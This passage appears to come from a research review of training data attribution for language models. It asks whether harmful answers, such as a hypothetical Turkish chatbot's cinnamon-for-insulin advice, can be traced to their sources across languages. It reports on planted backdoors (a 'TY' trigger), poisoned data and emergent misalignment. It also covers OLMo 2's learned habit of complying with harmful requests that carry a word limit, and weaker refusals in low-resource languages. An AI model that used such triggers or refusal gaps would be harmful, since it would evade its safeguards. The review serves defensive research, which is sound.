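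This is an inference from an invented example. Real gradients would not cancel so neatly, and someone would have to write a good contrasting answer. But adding that answer requires only one more gradient per query, so it would be easy to include in a cross-language test.

### Answer format can outweigh content

The invented example assumes that a text's language strongly affects its gradient. No one seems to have measured this directly, but the experiment that Kim and colleagues published in September 2026 shows that answer format, another surface feature, does.

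The test used five sets of questions, including trivia, math and code, each in seven formats. Cosine similarity, corrected for noise within each dataset, was about 0.4 when only the format matched and about 0 when only the questions did. By this measure, a trivia question and a math problem that both ended in "True" or "False" were more alike than the same trivia question in two formats.

The pattern held in models with 1 to 13 billion parameters from four families, and it was already present in the earliest pretraining checkpoints tested. Shared vocabulary in the answers can't fully explain it, because the analysis left out the parameters that represent individual tokens. When LESS, a gradient-based selection method, chose data to prepare a model for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, examples answered with a single letter were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the original pool.

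Language may not divide gradients as sharply as format did here. In the 2023 multilingual experiments, translations of high-scoring examples often scored highly too, which could hardly happen if gradients in different languages had nothing in common. A Turkish query might still match Turkish documents about anything before it matches English documents about cinnamon, but this is only a hypothesis.

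The effect probably also depends on which layers the score includes, since the middle layers are the least language-specific. Kim and colleagues combined all the layers, so their method could not show whether format matters less in some layers. They also did not apply a curvature correction, which might have reduced the weight of directions associated with a common format or language.

Testing the hypothesis would take little work, since Kim and colleagues used only 64 examples per dataset and retrained nothing. A researcher could translate the questions into Turkish, keep the format fixed, and measure how much similarity remains at each layer.

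### Look-alikes fool the gradients, and new wording defeats BM25

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao and colleagues tested how easily superficial resemblance misleads attribution methods. They mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless ones and had each method rank the whole set by influence on other unsafe examples. Then they made the task harder by adding safe examples that look unsafe, such as toxic requests followed by refusals.

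The table shows average precision, where 1 means that every unsafe example ranks above every safe one. The attribution results are for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. WildGuard is a separate model that detects unsafe text without using the Llama model.

| Method | Ordinary harmless data | With safe look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| LESS | 0.70 | 0.48 |
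| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| WildGuard | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The Turkish hospital page is the same kind of look-alike, and it has an advantage over the supplement pages because it is in the query's language.

In *DataDignity*, Li and colleagues built a benchmark called FakeWiki from invented encyclopedia articles and look-alikes, which cover the same topics but lack the facts needed to answer the test questions. They tested nine models with plain questions and with four kinds of rewording inspired by jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. The best of seven ordinary search methods ranked 35% of the true sources in its top ten results. A ranker trained to tell true sources from look-alikes raised this to 52%.

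That ranker looks for documents that support an answer, and does not estimate what the model would have output without them. It also needed training on answers whose sources were known. To use it on Turkish answers and English pages, someone would probably first have to create training examples whose known sources are in a different language from the answers.

Rewording also shows how much BM25 depends on shared words. Another *DATE-LM* test changed names in the documents that support a fact, for instance from Microsoft to Google, so that word matching would no longer work. On three models, BM25's recall in the top 50 was 0.24 to 0.31, while cosine similarity between gradients reached 0.49 to 0.63. BM25 had often scored highest in earlier versions of this kind of test, where the query and its source shared more words.

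BM25's nearly perfect scores in CATT probably depend on words that the query shares with its source documents. Every source document for a function contains the function's unique name, and so does the query. In the sorting task, the documents and the query share words like "red strap". Translation would remove matches on words like these, and it could also remove matches on function names if their spelling or script changes. BM25 would therefore probably lose much of its lead on a Turkish query with English sources, but neither benchmark tested translated queries.

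### Different methods often disagree

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (November 2026) shows why investigators should be careful about getting around these weaknesses by running several methods and trusting the documents they agree on. It applies twelve methods to seven fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's own representations, separate text encoders, and shared words.

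One test measured how often one method's scores predicted which of two random documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods in the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only when one method used text encoders and the other used shared words. Full rankings from gradients and from text encoders were barely correlated.

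The study measured agreement, not accuracy, so it doesn't show which family is right, but it does affect how much weight an investigator can put on agreement. Two gradient methods that both rank a supplement page highly may share an error, such as favoring its format. Agreement between a gradient method and a multilingual text encoder is better evidence because they are less likely to share an error. But the encoder's result shows only that the page resembles the answer, and the hospital page probably does too.

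## Can a whole multilingual training corpus be searched?

Researchers have run a gradient-based search over all the pretraining text of an 8-billion-parameter model, 160 billion tokens of English. For a large multilingual model, the same search would take about as much computation as training the model again. Searches that need less computation can cover more text, but some of them drop documents that share few words with the query, so they would miss most sources in other languages.

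Suppose the Ankara chatbot has 7 billion parameters and learned from 1 trillion tokens in a billion documents. To calculate a gradient, the software runs a document forward through the model and then works backward through the layers. This takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²² operations

In *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) processed up to 4,696 tokens per second with an 8-billion-parameter model on one A100, a data-center GPU. At that speed, processing a trillion-token corpus would take about 59,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $240,000 at their quoted cloud price of $4 an hour. Training on the corpus once takes about the same number of GPU-hours, because training consists mostly of calculating gradients.

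Saving the gradients would avoid repeating this work for the next query, but each gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, at 2 bytes a number, one document's gradient takes up 14 gigabytes, and a billion documents' gradients take up 14 exabytes. At the storage price Choe and colleagues give, $0.03 per terabyte per hour, keeping them would cost $420,000 an hour. Shortening each gradient to 4,096 numbers would reduce the total to about 8 terabytes, which would cost about 25 cents an hour to store.

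### One pass can serve many queries

A document's gradient doesn't depend on the query, so the software can calculate it once and compare it with many queries before discarding it. Grosse and colleagues call this query batching. The query gradients have to stay in memory, and only a handful would fit at full size, so the researchers replaced each layer's gradient with a much smaller approximation (a matrix of rank 32). This barely changed the scores for their 52-billion-parameter model and left room for hundreds of queries.

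An investigator could put the Turkish answer, its translations and several contrasting answers into the same pass with little extra computation. But she would have to choose them all beforehand, and a new question would need a new pass.

Batching doesn't reduce the computation needed for the pass itself, so Grosse and colleagues scanned only a sample of about 10 million sequences, or 5 billion tokens. They had estimated that 5 million sequences would usually be enough to find ten as influential as the top ten from a keyword search. Sampling is reasonable when many documents contribute to an output, but it works badly for finding forty pages in a trillion tokens, because a random sample of 5 billion tokens would miss all forty about four times in five.

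### A word filter can discard the source before scoring

As their other shortcut, Grosse and colleagues first ranked the corpus by words shared with the query, using TF-IDF (in this case a variant of BM25), then calculated gradients for only the top 10,000 sequences. For a billion documents, this would cut the number of gradients by a factor of 100,000.

If 1% of the corpus is in Turkish, 10 million Turkish documents are candidates for those 10,000 places. Everyday Turkish words would rank many of them above the English supplement pages, so the filter would almost certainly drop all forty. Even a perfect influence function couldn't recover them, because it would never be run on them.

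The investigator would still get a list of Turkish documents with genuine influence scores, but could not tell from it what the filter had removed. Grosse and colleagues warn that when two filtered queries produce different lists, the filter may have caused the difference. Comparing the lists for the Turkish answer and its English translation would therefore show little about whether the model relies on different sources in the two languages.

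OLMoTrace can search 4.6 trillion tokens in seconds because it looks up matching text in an index instead of computing gradients. The index lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that follows, so all copies of a phrase are next to each other. A single lookup finds the longest match starting at a given word. Liu and colleagues run it on one machine with 64 virtual processors, no GPU and 40 terabytes of fast storage.

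Even small changes in wording can defeat this kind of search, and translation changes nearly every word. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed identifiers, such as variable names. On a measure of how highly each method ranked the true source, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a method that compares sets of code fingerprints, for passages longer than 15 tokens. Each new name broke a long match into short fragments that many documents share.

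In *One Model, Many Morals*, about 3% of the text in more than 26,000 responses matched the training data word for word. The moral reasoning was broadly similar across languages, but the matching documents came from different parts of the corpus and different training stages depending on the language of the response. The model may have learned its reasoning from different documents in each language, but an exact-match tool would find different documents for each language even if the same ones had shaped all the responses.

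### Translating the query or searching by meaning

One remedy is to translate the Turkish answer into English and use the translation only in the filter. The software would then score the documents that pass the filter against the original Turkish answer, so the scores would still be based on what the chatbot wrote.

The investigator doesn't know that the source is in English, so she would repeat this for other languages. With 50 languages and 10,000 documents from each, she would have 500,000 candidates. If each is a thousand tokens long, calculating their gradients at the speed Choe and colleagues measured would take about 30 hours on one GPU.

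Translation helps most when the source states the claim in predictable words. A search could still miss a page that recommends "Ceylon bark" for "sugar trouble". It could also miss the page about replacing blood pressure pills with a herb, which may have influenced the answer without mentioning cinnamon.

The other remedy is a multilingual encoder, which gives a document and its translation similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. One search then covers every language the encoder handles well, and it can also find paraphrases. Embedding text takes only a forward pass, at about two operations per parameter per token. With a 300-million-parameter encoder, embedding the whole corpus would take 6 × 10²⁰ operations, one seventieth as many as the gradient pass.

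In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the word filter with an embedding search of this kind because they expected documents with similar meanings to be more relevant than documents with similar words. For the Ankara case, the encoder would have to handle Turkish. It would probably rank the Turkish hospital page above the supplement pages. If it ranked documents in the query's language higher, Turkish pages could again fill all 10,000 places. Reserving some places for each language would prevent that.

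Ren and colleagues' test provides some indirect evidence on searching by meaning. Searches using the models' own representations missed more than half of a query's translations, even among 200 or fewer candidates. An encoder trained to match translations should do better.

That test didn't measure how many foreign-language sources a filter would keep when searching a real corpus, which is what the investigator needs to know. She could estimate this by querying with Turkish documents that have known English translations in the corpus and counting how often each filter keeps the translations. She could also score a random sample of the documents a filter rejected. If some scored as highly as the documents it kept, the filter would be losing influential documents.

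### Compressed gradients can be stored and reused

TRAK calculates each gradient in full and then shortens it with a random matrix. Shortening the gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model to about 4,000 numbers each would take a matrix of 128 terabytes. LoGra, a method by Choe and colleagues, avoids this matrix. Like EK-FAC, it treats a layer's gradient as a product of incoming signals and output gradients. It compresses these two parts before multiplying them, so it never builds the full gradient, and its matrices need only about 1 gigabyte.

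LoGra stores the short gradients in an index. For each new query, it calculates the query's gradient and compares it with the stored ones. Choe and colleagues estimated that EK-FAC would need 11,300 GPU-hours to compare 256 queries with 1 billion tokens of text, mostly because it must recalculate the document gradients for every small batch of queries. LoGra made these comparisons about 6,500 times as fast. In retraining tests on small networks, it was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC and more accurate than the other methods they tried.

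However, their index took 3.5 terabytes for 1 billion tokens, because they kept far more than 4,096 numbers per passage. At that rate, a trillion tokens would need 3.5 petabytes, over 400 times the 8 terabytes estimated above.

Keeping more numbers per gradient makes weak matches easier to detect. When a random projection shortens two unrelated gradients to k numbers, their cosine similarity is typically about 1/√k away from zero, or 0.016 for 4,096 numbers. Among a billion unrelated documents, the highest similarity arising by chance would be roughly six times that, or 0.09, so a true source with a lower similarity could rank below unrelated documents. With 65,536 numbers, the highest chance similarity falls to about 0.02. If a Turkish query's gradient overlaps only weakly with that of its English source, heavy compression could hide the source even though the full gradients would have revealed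 it.

### TrackStar searched a whole English pretraining corpus

Chang and colleagues' work on TrackStar is the main study that traces facts at pretraining scale. They calculated a gradient for each of the 365 million passages in their corpus, without filtering them first, and kept 65,536 numbers per passage. The index was 87 terabytes, so a billion documents would need about 240 terabytes. Keeping more numbers per passage would probably have improved results for the 8-billion-parameter model, but they ran out of memory.

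TrackStar processes each gradient in four steps:

1. It divides each component by that component's typical size during training, so that a few unusually large ones don't dominate.
2. It shortens the gradient with a random projection.
3. It applies a curvature correction, which also reduces the weight of directions that the queries have in common.
4. It scales every gradient to the same length.

The last step mattered most. Without steps 3 and 4, a passage stating the fact appeared in the top ten for only 1.5% of facts. Adding step 4 raised this to 39.3%, and adding step 3 as well raised it to 51.5%.

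The third step might also help across languages. Chang and colleagues added it because their queries all followed sentence templates such as "X is located in the following country", and top-ranked passages often just resembled the template. If all the queries were in Turkish, it might also reduce the weight of features they share because of the language, and English sources would then rank higher. This is a guess, since Chang and colleagues worked only in English.

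Their experiments also show that results from small tests may not hold at scale. They measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first correct source always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. TRAK scored 0.401 when each query had 300 wrong candidates, but 0.001 when the candidates were all 19.6 million sentences in the dataset. The cross-language test used 200 candidates, so it could be just as poor a guide to searching a billion documents.

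Tracing false answers may be harder still. Chang and colleagues searched for the sources of the model's wrong answers to 1,592 questions. They found supporting passages for 28.5% of these answers, and many of the supported answers turned out to be acceptable after all. Far more of the top passages matched only part of the question or answer, such as a name, which suggests that the model was guessing. If the Ankara chatbot had guessed that cinnamon could replace insulin, even a perfect search might find no page that makes the claim.

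### Small encoders can imitate expensive scores

An encoder trained for attribution can require much less compute than calculating gradients. AirRep, an encoder that Sun and colleagues trained on the results of 10,000 small fine-tuning runs, stores 384 numbers per document, so a billion documents would take up less than a terabyte. It processes text about 80 times as fast as LoGra, and its index is 48 times smaller than that of the LoGra version it outperformed.

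*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) skips the fine-tuning runs and trains an encoder to reproduce gradient-based rankings. On a 4-billion-parameter model, Influcoder was 35 times as fast as LoGra. When searching 10,000 examples for 66 toxic ones, it took about 2 minutes, plus 4 minutes of setup, while the gradient method LESS took 80 minutes. Average precision was 0.65 for Influcoder and 0.66 for LESS.

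Both encoders depend on their training examples. Kachler and colleagues report that accuracy drops significantly on data unlike the encoder's training data, and a Turkish query with English sources could easily be such a case. Influcoder also reproduces errors in the gradients it is trained to approximate. If those gradients give documents in the query's language inflated scores, the encoder will too. Training it on pairs in different languages might help, but only if the gradient scores for those pairs are accurate.

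### STRIDE tests documents in groups

In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) estimate the effects of groups of documents and then work out which documents were responsible. They assign each document to several random groups and, for each group, train a small add-on that changes the finished model's predictions roughly as further training on that group would. For a given query, they switch on one add-on at a time and record how the loss changes. An algorithm then looks for a small set of documents that would explain all the changes.

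The search needs few groups of documents. If k of n documents are influential, the number of groups needed grows in proportion to k × log(n/k). This expression is about 617 for 50 influential documents among 11.4 million, and Dagli and colleagues used 1,000 groups. For 50 among a billion, it is about 840, though each group would be far larger and a single document's effect much harder to detect.

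They compared STRIDE with other methods on a model with 1.38 billion parameters, trained on 18.2 billion tokens:

| Method | LDS | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 0.167 | 9.9 |
| General-purpose text encoder | 0.128 | 3.0 |
| LoGra | 0.114 | 52.3 (extrapolated) |
| TF-IDF | 0.089 | 8.3 |
| Representation similarity | 0.074 | 24.1 |

AirRep was too slow to include, at an estimated 116 hours. STRIDE had the best score, but its correlation was still weak (0.167) and varied widely between queries (±0.131).

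STRIDE assumes that only a few documents influence a given behavior. That could hold for a behavior learned from forty supplement pages, but not for one learned from thousands of documents. Language could also be a problem, even though STRIDE never compares the words of the query and the document. The add-ons change the model's next-token predictions directly, bypassing its last layers. An add-on trained on English pages might therefore make *cinnamon* more likely without changing the probability of the Turkish word, *tarçın*.

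### Tracing a fine-tuned chatbot back to pretraining

The mother in Ankara was talking to a fine-tuned chatbot, but the supplement pages were probably in its pretraining data. Grosse and colleagues analyzed only pretrained models. They note that this kind of analysis shows how a model became able to give a response, but doesn't explain why the fine-tuned model gives that response instead of another.

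Bao and colleagues connect the two stages with a multi-stage influence function:

score = g_queryᵀ (H_fine-tuning + αI)⁻¹ (H_pretraining)⁻¹ g_document

The query's gradient comes from the fine-tuned model and the document's from the pretrained one. Each stage has its own curvature matrix, which the researchers approximate with EK-FAC. The formula assumes that fine-tuning kept the parameters close to their pretrained values, and α sets how strongly fine-tuning is assumed to hold them there. In the two pairs of models they checked, the total change in the parameters was at most 8% of their original size.

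They tested the formula on BLOOMZ, a fine-tuned version of BLOOM with 560 million parameters, using English facts. With little damping, it found supporting sentences more often than BM25 or an influence function that used only the fine-tuned model. With more damping, its lead over that influence function became small. Even the best results were far from perfect.

In another example, Bao and colleagues asked the 3-billion-parameter chatbot dolly-v2-3b where fortune cookies came from, and it answered China. The most influential Wikipedia article they found says that fortune cookies are not a tradition in China and that a very similar cookie existed in 19th-century Kyoto. The article is on topic but contradicts the answer, much as the hospital page contradicts the cinnamon claim.

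### How far are these searches from frontier models?

No published search combines a large model, a full corpus and a measure of influence at anything close to frontier scale:

| Search | Model size | Text searched |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoTrace | 32 billion parameters | 4.6 trillion tokens, exact matches only |
| TrackStar | 8 billion | 160 billion tokens, the full English corpus |
| STRIDE | 1.38 billion | 18.2 billion tokens |
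| Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion | About 5 billion tokens, a sample |
| LoGra | 8 billion | 1 billion tokens, a sample |

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) studied models with up to 12 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. But it sampled only about 1,000 sequences between each pair of checkpoints and measured how far each sequence moved the model toward its final parameters. The method doesn't use a query, so it can't trace a particular answer to training documents.

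Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, 94 times as many as TrackStar searched. Developers of the leading models in late 2026 rarely disclose their token counts, which are probably higher. One gradient pass over 15 trillion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 820 times as much computation as TrackStar's. With TrackStar's settings, the index would take up about 8 petabytes.

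A company that can afford to train such a model could probably afford to build the index once, though it would need a new one for each new model. An outsider investigating an open model such as Apertus, whose first generation was also trained on 15 trillion tokens, would have the data but probably not the money to index it. They would have to filter the documents first, using a method that can match text across languages, such as a Turkish answer to an English page.

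## Can attribution find the data behind a harmful behavior nobody planted?

In English, attribution methods can find some of the data behind a harmful behavior nobody planted. In one 2026 test, researchers traced a harmful behavior of a publicly released model to its training data. Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining cut the behavior by 63%. Nobody appears to have done this for a behavior learned in one language and shown in another. Several of the methods rely on an internal signal of harmfulness, which can be much less reliable in languages with little training data.

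Suppose the Ankara chatbot not only recommends cinnamon but also tells people to treat infections with honey and to stop taking their blood pressure pills. These answers share a tendency to talk people out of medical treatment, but no specific claim that an investigator could search for. The model could have learned that tendency from thousands of examples that mention none of these remedies.

### The query has to stand for the whole behavior

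A gradient method normally starts from one output, and much of a harmful output can be harmless text. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) asked a fine-tuned model how to get revenge. It recommended buying a weapon, but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech law. Influence functions traced the answer mainly to training examples about subjects like legal terms, tax relief and food.

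Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, found that long answers dilute the signal in this way, so they used known unsafe training examples as the query instead of the answer. To find these examples, a classifier picked out fewer than 200 suspicious ones and people confirmed which were unsafe. In one test, the training data contained about 41,800 conversations, of which 97 were unsafe and 127 were refusals of unsafe requests that could be mistaken for unsafe conversations.

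The method's average precision was up to 7.5% higher than that of the baselines, which included OpenAI's moderation service and the classifiers Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. For gender bias, where outputs are short enough to trace directly, the improvement was up to 44.1%. Models retrained on the filtered data were also safer. For the Ankara chatbot, a few confirmed English examples would allow the search to be done in English, but someone would have to find them first.

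Another solution is to contrast many answers. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers from a model to each of 44 questions. A second model scored the answers for harmfulness. The researchers weighted each answer's gradient by how far its score was from the average for that question, so harmful and harmless answers counted in opposite directions. Like Sindlinger and colleagues' subtraction of a wrong statement, this weighting mostly cancels what the answers have in common, possibly including their language.

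### A probe traced a behavior to OLMo 2's preference data

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied a behavior that nobody had planted. OLMo 2 7B learned it during preference training, which teaches a model to favor the accepted response in a pair over the rejected one. Before this stage, the model refused to write false information about a competitor. Afterward, it still refused the plain request, but complied 95% of the time when the request included a 50-word limit.

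They traced the behavior in five steps:

1. They generated 8,000 harmful requests and kept 150 that the model answered harmfully only after preference training and only with a formatting instruction.
2. They ran the responses from before and after preference training through the earlier model and averaged each response's activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text. Subtracting the earlier response's average from the later one's, and averaging over the 150 requests, gave a single direction, called a probe.
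3. They added the probe to the earlier model's activations. The model began to comply with harmful requests, but only when they included formatting instructions, so the probe had captured this particular behavior.
4. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they subtracted the rejected response's activations from the accepted response's. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the probe.
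5. They changed the top-ranked pairs, repeated the preference training, and tested the new model on 120 requests from real users.

Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs cut the behavior by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels in those pairs cut it by 78% but slightly reduced math performance. In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. GPT-4o had graded the responses when the dataset was built, and it may have scored some of them higher for following the formatting instructions.

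This is good causal evidence because the researchers retrained the model. With 30,000 pairs removed, the probe also beat a version of the gradient method LESS and an AI judge that rated toxicity, though both did better than the probe at the smallest number of removals. Ranking the data cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge.

The $30 doesn't include building the probe. Finding the 150 requests took about 3.2 million sampled responses, over four times as many as the judge had to score in the training data. LESS used the same 150 requests, so it depended on this sampling too.

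The investigator also has to know which behavior to look for. Xiao and Aranguri grouped random test prompts and training pairs by similarity and found a group of harmful requests that the model had started to answer. They don't claim that this alone would have revealed the role of formatting instructions.

They report no results by language. Because the probe is also a difference between responses in the same language, it might match Turkish pairs too. It would be easy to check whether translated pairs get similar scores.

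### Concept Influence traces a trait instead of an answer

Kowal and colleagues also start from a direction in the model's activations, but they can combine it with an influence function. They choose a direction v for a trait such as "evil" and measure how strongly the activations point that way (v · a). The gradient of this quantity then replaces the gradient of the answer:

score = ∇(v · a_query)ᵀ H⁻¹ g_document

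Two approximations avoid the slow gradient computation. Both ignore the curvature and the connection between parameters and activations, so the score depends only on how training on a document would shift its activations along v. Projection Difference estimates this shift as v · (a_training response − a_model's own response). Vector Filter uses only v · a_training response. For 1,000 examples, Vector Filter took 57 seconds, Projection Difference 142, and the full method 1,170, about the same as an ordinary influence function.

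The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves contained extreme opinions, insecure code, wrong math and bad medical advice, such as suggesting that a patient with diabetes skip every third insulin dose. They then removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples, retrained the models, and used an AI judge to rate how evil the answers were.

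On all four datasets, Concept Influence changed Qwen's evil rating more than ordinary influence functions did. Training only on the most influential insecure code raised the rating from about 1 to about 10 out of 100. For sycophancy, Projection Difference worked best on the opinions and medical advice datasets. The fast methods were less reliable when the training data looked unlike the test questions. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the wrong math answers that made the model more evil.

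Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations with some toxic content. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil rating of 0.8. All the evil ratings were low, so the safety gain is small in absolute terms.

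This experiment used only English conversations, and a direction built in one language may work better in some languages than in others. Kim and Kang (2026), cited in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), report that "evil" directions transfer asymmetrically between languages.

### Harmful-looking examples may not be the ones that matter

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice about one subject can make it harmful on many others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This effect can also spread from English training data to other languages, according to *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*. To see which training examples cause it, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. After fine-tuning, about 45% of the model's answers to a broad set of questions were misaligned.

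They retrained it after removing 20% of the examples, chosen in different ways:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | Little change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

All the examples were bad advice, but some did more damage than others, and WildGuard's ratings captured only part of the difference. The low-ranked examples were harmful too, since a model trained only on them still became misaligned. This limits how much filtering can help, and removing the most influential fifth of the examples left most of the behavior in place.

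The most influential examples also differed between models. Scores from one model helped with another, but less than the second model's own scores did. An investigator who can't access the Ankara chatbot therefore can't assume that a ranking from an open model applies to it.

The data behind a harmful behavior sometimes don't look harmful at all, as in the multilingual experiments by Hawkins and colleagues. A method that compares the model before and after training has a better chance of finding such data than a harmfulness classifier, but nobody seems to have tried such a method on this problem.

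### Representation gradient tracing works well on planted data

The team that found influence functions unreliable in 2024 later proposed representation gradient tracing (RepT) in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). RepT represents each example with two lists of numbers. The first is the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, which summarize the request. The second is a gradient showing how the activations at the first token of the response would have to change to make that response more likely. RepT joins the lists and ranks training examples by their cosine similarity to the query.

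The researchers tested it on Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. In each test they planted a known set of bad examples, took the same number of top-ranked examples, and counted how many of those were planted. The ranges cover the three models, and the last column shows the best result for each model among six other methods, including influence functions, TracIn, LESS and LoGra.

| Planted examples | RepT | Best other method |
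|---|---|---|
| 250 harmful answers among 5,000 examples | 97% to 99% | 24% to 29% |
| 250 backdoor examples among 5,000 | Over 99% | 5% to 8% |
| 100 false facts about silver among 1,000 | 94% to 98% | 39% to 53% |
| 100 false facts about Canada among 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 34% to 45% |

In the backdoor test, the trigger "TY" at the start of a prompt changed the sentiment of the response. The other methods barely beat the 5% that a random ranking would have scored. RepT was also fast. On a version of Llama-2 with all parameters fine-tuned, RepT took 26 minutes, while LESS took 140 hours.

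These results are impressive, but the task was probably easier than tracing an unplanted behavior. The rest of the data was ordinary instructions, with no look-alikes such as refusals of harmful requests. Half of RepT's description also records what the prompt looks like, so RepT may partly detect the letters "TY" instead of measuring their effect. The scores show that RepT can find planted examples, but not how much removing them would change the model.

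It's also unclear how well RepT would match a Turkish answer to English training data. RepT often uses the last layer, which is poorly suited to comparing languages, and its gradient comes from the first word of the response, which usually differs between the two languages.

### A model can learn to name the dataset it learned from

*DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the model on two versions of each example instead of ranking documents. One version is normal, and the other has a special debug token before the prompt and a tag naming the source dataset after the response. A developer can then add the token to any prompt, and the model will produce a tag along with its answer.

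DebugLM trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-8B on five datasets, covering subjects such as medical conversations, invented authors and common misconceptions. On average, the models named the right dataset for 95.9% and 95.7% of test questions, respectively. BM25 was right for 58% and 57%. A separate classifier with 1 billion parameters did slightly better than DebugLM, at 98.0% and 98.6%.

The classifier identified the dataset from the text alone, without examining the main model. DebugLM may likewise be recognizing the type of question it received, which wouldn't show what caused its answer. When Mo and colleagues changed two of the datasets to multiple-choice questions, DebugLM stayed accurate and the other methods failed. But those methods may have had only a single letter to work with, while DebugLM also had the question.

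Mo and colleagues argue that a dataset is the right unit for attribution because behaviors usually come from patterns across many examples, and developers tend to remove or reweight whole sources. The OLMo 2 case offers some support. Twenty AI models wrote its preference data, and removing every pair with a response from the four ranked worst cut the harmful behavior by 84%, more than removing 30,000 selected pairs. However, if the twenty models had contributed equally, this would have removed over a third of the data, while the 30,000 pairs made up 8%. Different ranking methods also picked different sets of four models.

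Dataset-level answers suit fine-tuning best, because it often uses a manageable number of named sources. A tag like "English web text" would be nearly useless for finding the forty cinnamon pages. The investigator could use tags to narrow the search and then rank the documents within one source.

Tags could also be misleading across languages. If the model's Turkish data came from one dataset and its English data from another, it might learn to give every Turkish answer the Turkish dataset's tag, even when the content came from the English dataset. A fair test would be to ask the model in Turkish about something found only in the English dataset. DebugLM would have to be part of training from the start, so it can't help with an existing chatbot.

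### Does an English harmfulness direction work in other languages?

A harmfulness direction is usually the average of a model's activations on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Two recent studies reached different conclusions about how well a direction computed in one language works in another. Both measure how well the direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones with AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1.

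In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with a lot of online text, but only 43.9% in those with very little, such as Swahili and Khmer. A direction built from ten of the better-resourced languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts, with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages. Harmful prompts scored lower in the poorly resourced languages, so a cutoff chosen in English could miss many of them. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models often represent the harm but fail to act on it.

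Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that this test was too easy, because its harmless prompts looked nothing like the harmful ones. They trained a probe on English and applied it to nine other languages, once with unrelated harmless prompts and once with prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of safe requests that sound dangerous and unsafe ones that resemble them. These are some of their AUC results for Qwen2.5-7B:

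| Language | Unrelated harmless prompts | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Arabic | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 |

A second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, showed a similar pattern. Poor translation doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since the Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations were about equally good but Telugu lost far more accuracy. Tokenization might explain some of the rest, since the effect of a language's resources was no longer statistically significant once Balani and Panda accounted for how many tokens each language needs per word. Nine languages are too few to separate the two causes. The paper also describes the XSTest prompts inconsistently, at one point calling the same set both harmful and safe.

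The two results can both be right. A model may have a usable harmfulness signal in Amharic that detects dangerous subjects better than dangerous intentions. Aziz and colleagues also showed that adding their direction to the activations could restore refusals in many of the weaker languages, so the direction doesn't just measure wording.

Look-alikes matter for attribution because a training corpus is full of them, such as the Turkish hospital page that refutes the cinnamon claim. Neither study included Turkish, but Turkish has far more online text than Amharic, so its results would probably be closer to those for Arabic or Hindi. Results would probably be worse for related languages with less text. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found that an English refusal direction was less effective at restoring refusals in Bashkir, a relative of Turkish,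 than in Belarusian.

### Which methods depend on such a direction?

The methods differ in how much they would suffer if a direction transferred poorly:

| Method | What represents the behavior | Does it need a direction for the behavior? | Tested across languages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and Aranguri's probe | Change in responses during training | Yes | No |
| Concept Influence | A trait such as "evil" | Yes | No |
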